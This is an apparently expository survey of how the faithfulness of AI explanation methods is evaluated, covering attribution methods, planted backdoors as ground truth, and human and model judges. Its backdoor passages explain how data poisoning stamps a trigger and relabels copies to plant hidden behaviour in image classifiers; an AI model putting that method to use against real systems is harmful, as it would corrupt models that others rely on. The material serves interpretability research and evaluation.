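# Testing whether explanations of AI models are faithful when no correct explanation is known: perturbation tests and planted backdoors

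## What faithfulness, attribution and backdoor mean

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that studies why a trained model gave a particular output. Most current models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose millions of internal numbers are set by training rather than by a programmer. People cannot tell from those numbers why a photograph got a particular label, so researchers have devised many methods that explain an output afterwards, usually by marking the parts of the input that mattered most. Such an explanation is faithful if the parts it marks are the parts the model relied on. This is hard to check because nobody knows the correct explanation for an ordinary trained network.

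Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, trained an image classifier to output "tench", a freshwater fish, for any picture with a small yellow square on it. They then drew saliency maps, which are overlays that brighten the pixels an explanation method scores as important. For a photograph of a harvester in a hayfield, the classifier gave the right label and the map highlighted the harvester. When they added the square to the corner of the same photograph, the classifier output "tench" and the map highlighted the hay. We know the second map is wrong because the hay was in both versions and the square was the only change. Usually there is no planted square, so no one can tell whether a map that highlights the hay is right or wrong.

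### Models, predictions and class scores

In these tests, a model is a function that takes in numbers and returns numbers. An image goes in as a list of pixel intensities. A classifier returns one number for each label, and its prediction is the label with the largest number. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples.

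The score for a class comes in two forms. The logit is the raw score, which can be any size and can be negative. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $P_c$ is its probability, which also depends on the logits of the other classes. Suppose the logits for tench, harvester and dog are 5, 3 and 1, so the probability of tench is 0.87. Lowering the harvester logit to 1 raises the probability of tench to 0.96, although the tench logit has not changed. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits when they searched for the image that best typifies a class. Anyone who tests an explanation by recording a class's probability can pick up a change that occurred only in another class's logit.

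### Attribution, faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution gives each input feature a score for its importance to one prediction. The features are pixels or patches in an image, and words in a text. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines an attribution as a list of numbers $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to the prediction relative to a baseline. The baseline is an input that represents the absence of all features, such as an all-black image. It is needed because measuring a feature's effect means comparing the output with what it would have been without that feature. Some methods give negative scores to features that count against the label, while others give only positive scores. Many tests use only the ranking of the scores, not their sizes.

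Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on for its output, whereas plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the two should be kept strictly separate and that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement at all. They define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's "reasoning process". An attribution cannot fully meet that definition because it is a list of scores, which identifies the features that counted but not how the model combined them.

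An explanation can easily have one of these properties without the other. The model classified the stamped harvester as a fish because of the yellow square. That explanation is faithful, but it would not convince anyone who didn't know how Lin and colleagues had trained the model. Convincing explanations can also be unfaithful. Developers can train a text generator on explanations that people wrote and attach it to a classifier. The resulting prose may read very well, but nothing in the set-up ties it to the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes it for the actual basis of the prediction. They also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses some information about it.

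Some papers use the word "fidelity", usually to mean faithfulness. In *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Yang, Du and Hu (2019) pair it with "persuasibility", which covers how well users understand an explanation and how satisfied they are with it. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field's mathematical definitions and found papers that use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity.

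### Attribution methods that use gradients

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one input number changes slightly. Software computes the gradients for every pixel in a single backward pass through the network, so gradient-based methods are fast, but they need access to the model's weights.

The **input gradient** is the simplest attribution method. Simonyan and colleagues scored each pixel by the largest absolute gradient of the class logit across the pixel's colour channels. The method is motivated by linear models, where the logit is a weighted sum of pixels and large weights mark important pixels. A deep network is not linear, but it is roughly linear very close to a given image, and the gradient gives the weights of that local approximation.

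The approximation can fail badly. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though setting it to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

Their remedy is **integrated gradients**. The method starts at the baseline, moves in a straight line to the actual input, takes the gradient at points along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. With $b$ for the baseline and $F$ for the model's output:

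$$a_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(b + \alpha(x - b))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is their product, 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

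**Grad-CAM** (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on a late layer of the network instead of on the pixels. Convolutional image networks pass a picture through a series of filters, and each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a small grid of activations that roughly follows the picture's layout. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class logit over each grid to get one weight per filter, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative values to zero. The result has the resolution of the grid, which is 14 by 14 in some common networks. A picture 224 pixels wide then gets one value for every block of 16 by 16 pixels, which is why Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM appear in the same comparisons. Guided backpropagation computes an input gradient but sets negative signals to zero on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM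 multiplies that sharper map by the Grad-CAM map.

### Attribution methods that query the model

The remaining methods need only the model's outputs. They change the input, run the model again, and work out importance from how the output changes.

**Occlusion** is the simplest way to do this. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In their picture of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and changed the prediction to "tennis ball". Feature ablation is a variant that blanks out fixed groups of pixels instead of sliding a window across the image.

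**LIME**, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), removes many parts of the input at once and estimates each part's effect statistically. It divides an image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random subsets of them, and records the model's probability for each altered copy. It then fits a small linear model that predicts the probability from which patches were present, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients are the attribution. For text, the method drops words instead. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only local fidelity, meaning that the linear model should match the classifier near this one input. They also point out that if a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of patches can express the reason.

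**Shapley-value methods** borrow from game theory a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Start with no features, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. In symbols, with $N$ for the set of all features and $f(S)$ for the output when only the features in $S$ are present:

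$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The number of subsets doubles with every extra feature, so practical versions use only a sample of them. They also need a way to represent absent features, since an image model expects every pixel, and a common answer is to fill the gaps with values from the training data. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave these methods their usual name, SHAP, and showed that a regression like LIME's yields Shapley values with the right weights.

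Sound methods can still disagree. For example, suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline sets both to 0, and the input is 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first number, because it is the smaller one along the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley rule splits the credit equally, because raising either number alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who worked out the example, concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Disagreement between two maps therefore doesn't prove that either method is faulty, and a test has to use information from outside the methods.

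### How poisoning creates a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model so that a chosen pattern in the input produces a chosen output. The pattern is called the trigger and the output is called the target label. Some papers call a backdoor a trojan.

The idea of a backdoor comes from computer security. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a hypothetical customer who pays an outside firm to train a road-sign classifier. The model passes the customer's accuracy checks, but it labels any stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. Because the customer has specified the network's architecture, the attacker cannot add a separate sticker detector and has to encode it in the ordinary weights.

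Data poisoning is the usual way to plant a backdoor. The attacker, or the experimenter in the studies that follow, copies some training images, stamps the trigger on each copy, and replaces its true label with the target label. A stamped harvester and a stamped dog, for example, are both labelled "tench". The model then trains on the original images and the stamped copies together. Because the stamped copies have little in common apart from the trigger, it is the one reliable guide to their label, and training adjusts the weights to respond to it. The copies can be a tiny share of the data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 to a training set of around 600,000 images for one of their attacks.

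Lin and colleagues write the stamping step as a formula:

$$x' = (1 - M)\cdot x + M \cdot \Delta$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the stamped one, $\Delta$ the trigger pattern, and $M$ a mask, which is a grid with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Each pixel of $x'$ comes from the pattern where the mask is 1, from the original image where it is 0, and from a blend of the two where it is in between. For a yellow square in the corner, $M$ is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, and $\Delta$ is yellow inside the square. The mask also shows exactly which pixels should be bright in a correct saliency map.

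Before using such a model, the experimenter checks its accuracy on clean test images, which should stay close to that of a model without the backdoor. The experimenter also checks the attack success rate, the share of stamped test images that the model gives the target label. Chen and colleagues give anything above 90% as an example of a high rate. If the trigger often fails, the model may not be relying on it much, and a map that misses the square could be correct. If accuracy on clean images has fallen sharply, the model is a poor stand-in for the classifiers people use.

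### Perturbing the input and planting a cause

Researchers who want to test faithfulness can change the input or change the model.

Perturbation tests change the input but not the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a saliency map as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others. If that claim is right, deleting the highest-ranked pixels should change the prediction, while deleting the lowest-ranked ones should hardly affect it. This kind of removal test checks whether the output depends on the features that the explanation ranks highest. It needs no correct explanation and works on any model. However, a photograph with holes in it may be an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data, so the result may partly reflect the model's response to the holes. The test is also somewhat circular for occlusion and LIME, because both compute their scores by blanking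 out patches of the image.

Planting a known cause means training a model so that the experimenter knows why it gives a certain output. The cause can be a backdoor or an artificial shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a proper reason for it. Either can serve as ground truth, a correct explanation that the experimenter has independently of the method under test. The experimenter then checks whether the method finds the planted cause. The result is much easier to score than that of a removal test, but it concerns a deliberately altered model, and a method that finds a planted yellow square might still miss whatever an ordinary network relies on.

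## Why no correct explanation is available to compare with

No correct explanation is known for an ordinary trained network, for three reasons. Training leaves no record of the network's reasons in human terms. More than one explanation can fit the same behaviour. And "what the model relied on" has no exact meaning until someone specifies which comparison counts. Better tools for looking inside networks might provide the missing record, but someone would still have to define what counts as reliance.

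### Training leaves no record of reasons

The labels in a training set give only the right answers, not the reasons for them. A photograph is labeled "harvester" without a note that the wheels matter more than the hay, and any weights that produce the right labels will do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe neural networks as grown rather than built. They also point out how odd it is that researchers don't know how a network reaches its answers, given that they know every weight, can compute the exact output for any input, and can change any internal value and run the network again. Nobody can read from the weights whether the network identified the harvester by its wheels or by the hay.

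When explanation methods disagree, there is no known correct explanation to check them against. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, applied four methods to one neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. The input gradient ranked a family-history score first. SHAP ranked glucose first and treated the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while LIME and integrated gradients treated it as evidence for diabetes.

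Yang and colleagues attribute the lack of ground truth partly to differences in what audiences want. For example, the engineers of a self-driving car may want a detailed explanation and its drivers a short one. These differences are a reason to doubt that one explanation can be the most useful for everyone, but they do not change the problem of faithfulness, because both groups need an explanation that is accurate about the car.

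### Several explanations fit the same behaviour

Even an exhaustive search inside a network may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for the researchers to enumerate its parts and look for which of these ways it used.

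They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of neurons and connections that reproduce the network's outputs when everything else is removed. They found 85 that did so perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that might implement each one. A place counted as a match only if changing the network's internal values there altered its output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

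Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow them to one.

These counts overstate the variety somewhat, because the same algorithm in two different places counts as two explanations. The networks are also toy models, and Méloux and colleagues concede that large language models may behave differently. They found that training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Still, even in the tiny XOR network, two different algorithms passed the same strict test, so passing it cannot show that an explanation is the correct one.

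### A known program without a settled attribution

Suppose a program outputs "negative" if a review contains the word "terrible" or the word "awful", and "positive" otherwise. Given the review "Terrible food, awful service", it outputs "negative". Even though we can read the whole program, we can't say which word it relied on, because either word alone would have produced the same output.

Deleting either "terrible" or "awful" alone leaves the output "negative", because the remaining word is enough to produce it. Deleting both flips the output to "positive". If we write $f = 1$ for "negative" and $f = 0$ for "positive", a method that deletes one word at a time gives each word a score of $1 - 1 = 0$.

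Under the Shapley rule, "terrible" raises the output from 0 to 1 if it arrives first and changes nothing if it arrives second, and its score is the average:

$$\phi_{\text{terrible}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The same sum gives "awful" a half.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used the logical expression "1 OR 1" to make this point against methods that mask one value at a time. Their method gives each value a Shapley score of ⅛. It treats a masked value as unknown and averages over 0 and 1, so the expected result is ¾ when both values are masked, and the two values share the remaining ¼. The size of the scores therefore depends on how a method treats masked values.

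Philosophers call a case like this overdetermination. In David Lewis's counterfactual theory of causation, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without the cause. By that standard, the output depends on neither word. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that most causal research on neural networks assumes this theory and so systematically misses causes that are each sufficient alone.

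It is tempting to say that the scores of 0 and 0 are simply wrong. But they correctly predict what happens when either word goes missing, which the Shapley scores do not:

| Deleted | Actual drop in output | Drop predicted by 0 and 0 | Drop predicted by ½ and ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| "awful" | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| both words | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If only single deletions count, scores of 0 and 0 are a perfect explanation. If all three deletions count equally, those scores have a mean squared error of 1/3, compared with 1/6 for the Shapley scores and 1/9 for scores of 1/3 each. The best explanation of the same program therefore depends on which deletions are counted.

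*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) attributes the difficulty to the explanations themselves, which can be read as making different claims. A list of highlighted words may claim that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words are enough to support it. A list of scores may predict the effect of each change to the input, rank the features, or only identify the top few. An explanation is neither accurate nor inaccurate until someone specifies which of these claims it makes. The paper also proves that published measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

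The choice can matter a good deal to the person who gets the explanation. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a scoring model in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, though neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule gives the two interacting factors 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had the applicant's credit use wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Scoring each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would fix this case, but when an applicant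 has two bad factors and either is enough to trigger a penalty, this method gives both a score of zero, as it does with the two words.

### Three assumptions beneath existing tests

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three such assumptions behind the tests in use by 2020. They did not argue that the assumptions are true, and even the two-word program raises problems for all three.

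The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. An explanation that can make predictions itself, such as a short list of rules, is also unfaithful if its decisions differ from the model's.

The two-word program can be written in two ways that provide a counterexample. One version searches for "terrible" first, and for "awful" only if "terrible" is absent. The other searches in the opposite order. Both give the same prediction for every possible review, but on "Terrible food, awful service" each stops after finding a different word. A faithful account of the process should differ between them, but under the first corollary that difference would be a fault. Rawal and colleagues argue for the opposite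 rule, that explanations should show the differences between models that make the same predictions by different processes. The corollary about rule lists is better supported. It requires only the other half of the assumption, that the same process gives the same predictions, so a rule list whose predictions differ from the model's must misdescribe the model's process.

The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on two similar inputs exactly when its reasoning on them is similar. Its corollary is that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. The reviews "Terrible food, bad service" and "Bad food, awful service" mean nearly the same, and the program calls both negative. But the decision depends on "Terrible", the first word, in one review and "awful", the third word, in the other, so an attribution that marked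 the same position in both would be wrong. The program applied the same rule both times, but an attribution only marks words and cannot state the rule.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. It supports the limited claim that heat-maps can be faithful "under certain circumstances", and removal tests also rely on it. The table above is a counterexample, because deleting each word separately requires both scores to be 0, but deleting both words together requires the scores to add up to 1. A removal test that deletes only the top-ranked word would reject an explanation that had correctly identified both words.

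### Why disproof is easy and proof nearly impossible

A claim that a method is faithful covers every input, so one counterexample refutes it. Confirming the claim under the prediction assumption would require checking a vast number of similar inputs, perhaps the entire input space. Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that one paper after another had constructed a case in which some method fails.

They expect the pattern to continue because of the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more things than boxes, some box must hold at least two things. An explanation is simpler than the model, so some different reasoning processes must end up with the same explanation. The Shapley scores are an example. If the program is changed to output "negative" only when *both* words are present, each word still gets a half on the same review. Deleting one word flips the new program's output but not the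 old one's, even though their attributions are identical.

If every method is bound to fail somewhere, calling a method "unfaithful" doesn't help anyone choose between them. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for degrees of faithfulness, so that researchers can say when a method is faithful enough to use. The degree might vary by model and task, so a method might work well for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but badly for question answering. It might also vary across inputs, so a user could trust the explanation of one decision, or of a group of similar ones, even though the method fails elsewhere. They left the formal definition to others.

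That definition again has to name the comparisons, because otherwise the scores of 0 and 0 could be called either perfect or poor. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), for example, defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance. It also requires that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs, so that the test does not measure its reaction to unfamiliar ones.

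### A hidden fact or an incomplete requirement

There are two ways to understand the lack of a known correct explanation. The first is that one exists but is hidden. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network contains an "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. On their view, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps, and not only its outputs, match the network's at each layer. They support this view with a version of the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. They also conjecture that people could understand the ur-explanation, and say that their field depends on this conjecture.

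The XOR results are evidence against this reading, but they do not refute it. They show that many incompatible explanations can meet current criteria, and someone who defends the reading can reply that the criteria are too weak.

On the other reading, the requirement is incomplete. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness sets the model's behaviour as the standard but leaves open what the explanation claims and which comparisons test it. Once someone specifies both, the answer is definite. They limit the argument to attributions and highlighted features, and within those limits it seems right. We know everything about the two-word program and still cannot say whether its scores should be zeros or halves. A full trace of the version that stops at "terrible" would include that word, but the output would have been the same without it. We would still have to choose whether the explanation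 should report what the program read or what its output depended on.

A planted reference serves a different purpose under each of the two readings. If the fact is merely hidden, planting a backdoor lets the experimenter know it, and the main worry is whether training planted what the experimenter intended. A network trained on images stamped with a yellow square might use only one edge of the square, or its colour. A map that highlights only that edge could then be correct but score poorly against a reference that covers the whole square. Rawal and colleagues object to fixed references because networks can detect the same object from different pixels, and using one reference for all of them hides the difference.

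If the requirement is incomplete, the backdoor does not reveal a general answer. It is useful because the usual comparisons agree. Adding the square makes the model label almost any picture "tench", and removing it restores the label "harvester", so the square is both sufficient and necessary for the output. This agreement depends on the design. If a picture contains two different triggers, each enough by itself, deleting either one changes nothing, as with the two words. The same can happen within a single trigger. If half the square is enough to set off the backdoor, deleting any one pixel has no effect, so every pixel scores zero. The experimenter can then say that the square caused the output, but not how a map should divide the credit among the square's pixels.

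## Whether people can judge if an explanation is faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people how good an explanation is cannot test whether it is faithful. They reason that people want explanations because they do not understand the model, and that anyone who understood it well enough to check an explanation would not need one. For the same reason, nobody can label examples for training an automatic judge, because they would first have to know which explanations were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings measure plausibility, and that tests of faithfulness should leave them out.

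Raters who don't know how a model works can only compare its explanation with their own idea of a good reason for the answer. Wheels are a good reason to call something a harvester, so a map that highlights the wheels looks right to them, whether or not the model used the wheels. Their ratings will mislead them when the model relies on something irrelevant, such as a yellow square, which is when people most need an explanation. This would do little harm if models usually relied on good reasons, since plausible explanations would then usually be faithful too.

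### What ratings respond to

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists about models that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For 97 of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the explanations so that the features with the smallest contributions appeared to matter most. The two groups did not differ significantly in how reasonable they found the explanations. Instead, the people who saw the scrambled versions lost confidence in the model, although it was the same model.

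This is worse than Jacovi and Goldberg's argument predicts, because the scrambled explanations should have scored lower if the ratings had measured plausibility. Many participants seem to have rated the tool rather than its output. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant, and one of 11 data scientists whom the researchers observed in person reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". People with more machine-learning experience gave the explanations lower ratings, but the correlation was weak (−0.17), and lower ratings could reflect general scepticism rather than an ability to tell false explanations from true ones.

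Ratings also depend on the reader's task. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. One type of explanation showed four similar plates of food, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's decision, and 62% preferred the AI that showed similar plates. In another, people had to judge the fat content themselves with the AI's help, and 63% of the 65 who saw explanations preferred the AI that listed ingredients. When 11 more people did this second task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar plates, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention. Thinking aloud can't have changed how faithful the explanations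 were, because faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model.

Unlike the previous two studies, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared people's ratings with several known levels of accuracy. It used 200 participants and a simulated classifier that sorted graphs into two classes. The researchers had decided which stretch of each graph determined its class, so they could make the stretch highlighted by the explanation overlap with it by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted the classifier's decisions and rated their understanding. The ratings correlated with their success at predicting only in the group whose explanations were fully correct. This makes the ratings hard to use, because raters usually don't know whether an explanation is correct.

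*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared people's ratings with automated metrics for explanations that state what change to the input would have changed the output. The ratings and metrics were only weakly related, and combining several metrics did not reliably improve the match. The paper treats this as a weakness of the metrics, which is fair if the aim is to predict what users will like. But matching ratings like those in Kaur and colleagues' survey would not make a metric better at measuring faithfulness.

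### Boxes and rationales that people marked

Some tests that appear automatic also depend on human judgement. Annotators draw a box around the object in each photograph, or mark the words in a review that justify the review's label. Researchers then score an explanation by how well it matches these annotations. In the pointing game, a saliency map scores a hit if its brightest pixel falls inside the box. Intersection over union divides the area the map and the box share by the total area they cover together.

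For the stamped photograph, an annotator would draw the box around the harvester. Because the test measures agreement with the annotator, a map that highlighted the harvester would get full marks and one that highlighted the yellow square would get zero, even though the square made the model answer "tench".

Jacovi and Goldberg object that such gold labels reflect what people think the model should do. They add that explanations must work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. For example, if a model classifies a picture of a harvester as a fish, no annotator can mark which part of the picture makes it a fish.

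A catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, classifies these tests by where the reference comes from. Comparing an explanation with human annotations measures plausibility. The comparison can measure faithfulness if the researchers generated the data so that each label has only one possible reason. Either way, the test assumes that an accurate model uses the intended reason, when it may have learned a shortcut or a valid reason that the annotators missed. The catalogue repeats a recommendation to test only correct, confident predictions. This makes the assumption safer but excludes the mistakes, which developers most want to understand.

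### Better decisions from unfaithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject testing faithfulness by measuring whether people make better decisions with the explanations than without them, even though this avoids relying on opinions. They invent a heat-map whose highlighted words have nothing to do with the model's decisions. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the answers that come with sensible-looking words and doubt the rest. If there are two possible answers and the model is right 75 times out of 100, a user who accepts the answers with content words and reverses the answers with punctuation will be right all 100 times.

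Something similar to this example happened in Buçinca and colleagues' second experiment. People who saw the AI's recommendations with explanations answered 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for those who saw only the recommendations. The researchers had simulated the AI, so there was no trained model for the explanations to be faithful to. The explanations helped because the AI's mistakes came with visible oddities, such as a plate of churros matched with sweet potato fries. People trusted and preferred the explanations that listed ingredients, but when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with those lists, compared with 63% with explanations that showed similar plates.

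These are good reasons to choose one design over another in a nutrition app, but they are not evidence of how a model reached its answers.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

The argument against ratings doesn't rule out every test that involves people. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and its explanation and predicts the model's output. The prediction is then compared with the actual output, so nobody has to rate the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg credit the idea to Doshi-Velez and Kim and raise no objection to it. They group it with tests of whether a rule list makes the same decisions as the model. A heat-map doesn't produce decisions, so a person uses it to predict the model's.

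Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment predicted the AI's decisions well above chance. Accuracy was lower when explanations had 70% overlap with the correct ones than when they had 100%, but it fell no further at 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Some people predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. A test like this can catch a bad explanation but may miss one that is moderately wrong.

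People may also predict an AI's answers well without using the explanations. In Buçinca and colleagues' first experiment, participants predicted the AI's answers after being shown the true fat content of each meal. The AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have predicted about 75% of its answers correctly. Participants averaged 64% with either type of explanation. Researchers need a comparison group that sees no explanations to tell what the explanations contributed.

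A bigger loophole is that an explanation can reveal the model's output without describing how the model reached it. The invented heat-map does this by highlighting content words when the model is right and punctuation when it is wrong. If there are two possible answers, a reader who knows the right one and has noticed this pattern can predict the model's answer every time. The heat-map would therefore get a perfect score even if it chose which content words or punctuation marks to highlight at random.

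The loophole can be removed by showing the reader the explanation for one input and asking them to predict the output for another input without a new explanation, because random words don't help with that prediction. But this still tests only whether the explanation predicts what the model does. A program that looks for "terrible" before "awful" gives the same outputs as one that looks for them in the opposite order, so correct predictions can't show which one is running.

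### Raters who know part of the mechanism

Jacovi and Goldberg's first premise is reasonable for a single model, because we don't need an explanation of a model we already understand. But researchers usually want to evaluate an explanation method that they will use on other models. They can find out how one model works through slow analysis or privileged access, check whether the method gives the same answer, and then apply the method to models where nobody knows the answer.

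The knowledge can be partial. Someone who knows how Lin and colleagues trained their classifier can reject the map that highlights the hay, but still can't say whether a map that highlights only one edge of the square is right. General expertise in machine learning can't replace this specific knowledge of the model.

However, this does little to justify ratings. Once the experimenter has recorded the square's location as a mask, a program can measure how much the explanation overlaps with it, and a person's opinion adds nothing. So the rule against rating explanations holds up better than its premise that people can't know whether an explanation is faithful. People sometimes can know, but a rating is a less exact way to use that knowledge. Asking people to find a planted flaw they haven't been told about is a different kind of test, because it measures what the explanation lets them discover.

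### What readers take an explanation to mean

Only people can say what they understand an explanation to mean, and this matters for faithfulness. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg looked at text classifiers made up of a selector, which picks out some words, and a predictor, which sees only those words and gives the label. Other researchers had called the selected words a faithful explanation because the predictor provably had no other input.

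But suppose the selector processes the whole review, classifies it as positive, and encodes this by highlighting words near the beginning instead of the end. The predictor can then get the label from the position of the highlight without using the words themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a "Trojan explanation", a term unrelated to backdoors. To test whether it could happen in practice, they trained a separate classifier to predict a system's output from only the positions of the highlighted words. On one set of film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another, compared with 50% for random guessing. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions.

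In another of their examples, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The classifier has learned to treat "Iran" as a sign of a negative review, and its selector was trained to imitate human highlights. People would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so the selector highlights "disappointed" and the predictor outputs "negative". The highlight is plausible, and it is the predictor's only input, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" in the review would have flipped the answer.

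Jacovi and Goldberg say that such highlights mislead because readers attribute a purpose to them. They call this social attribution. A reader may take the highlighted text as a summary the model used to make its decision, or as evidence for a decision it had already made. The reader may also assume that the highlighted text alone is enough for the decision, or that it includes everything that influenced the decision. They call an explanation aligned if the model behaves as readers of the explanation assume.

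They propose reversing the order. The model first makes a prediction from the full text, and the selector then looks for words that are enough for the same model to make the same prediction. This guarantees that the highlighted words are sufficient, but the model may have used other words too, so the method works only for readers who take the highlight as supporting evidence.

Human judgement is therefore useful before the test, when someone has to specify what the explanation implies about the model. Researchers can ask readers what they think a highlight means, then run the model to check whether that is true. They should not ask readers to judge whether it is true, or reward highlights for looking convincing, which is how the selector learned to hide "Iran".

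### Language models as judges

Many researchers now use a language model in place of human raters because it is much cheaper. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) cites evidence that strong models agree closely with human preferences. This agreement doesn't show that they can judge faithfulness, because people may prefer an explanation that is unfaithful. A language model that is given only the input, the output and the explanation has no more access than a person does to the mechanism that produced the output.

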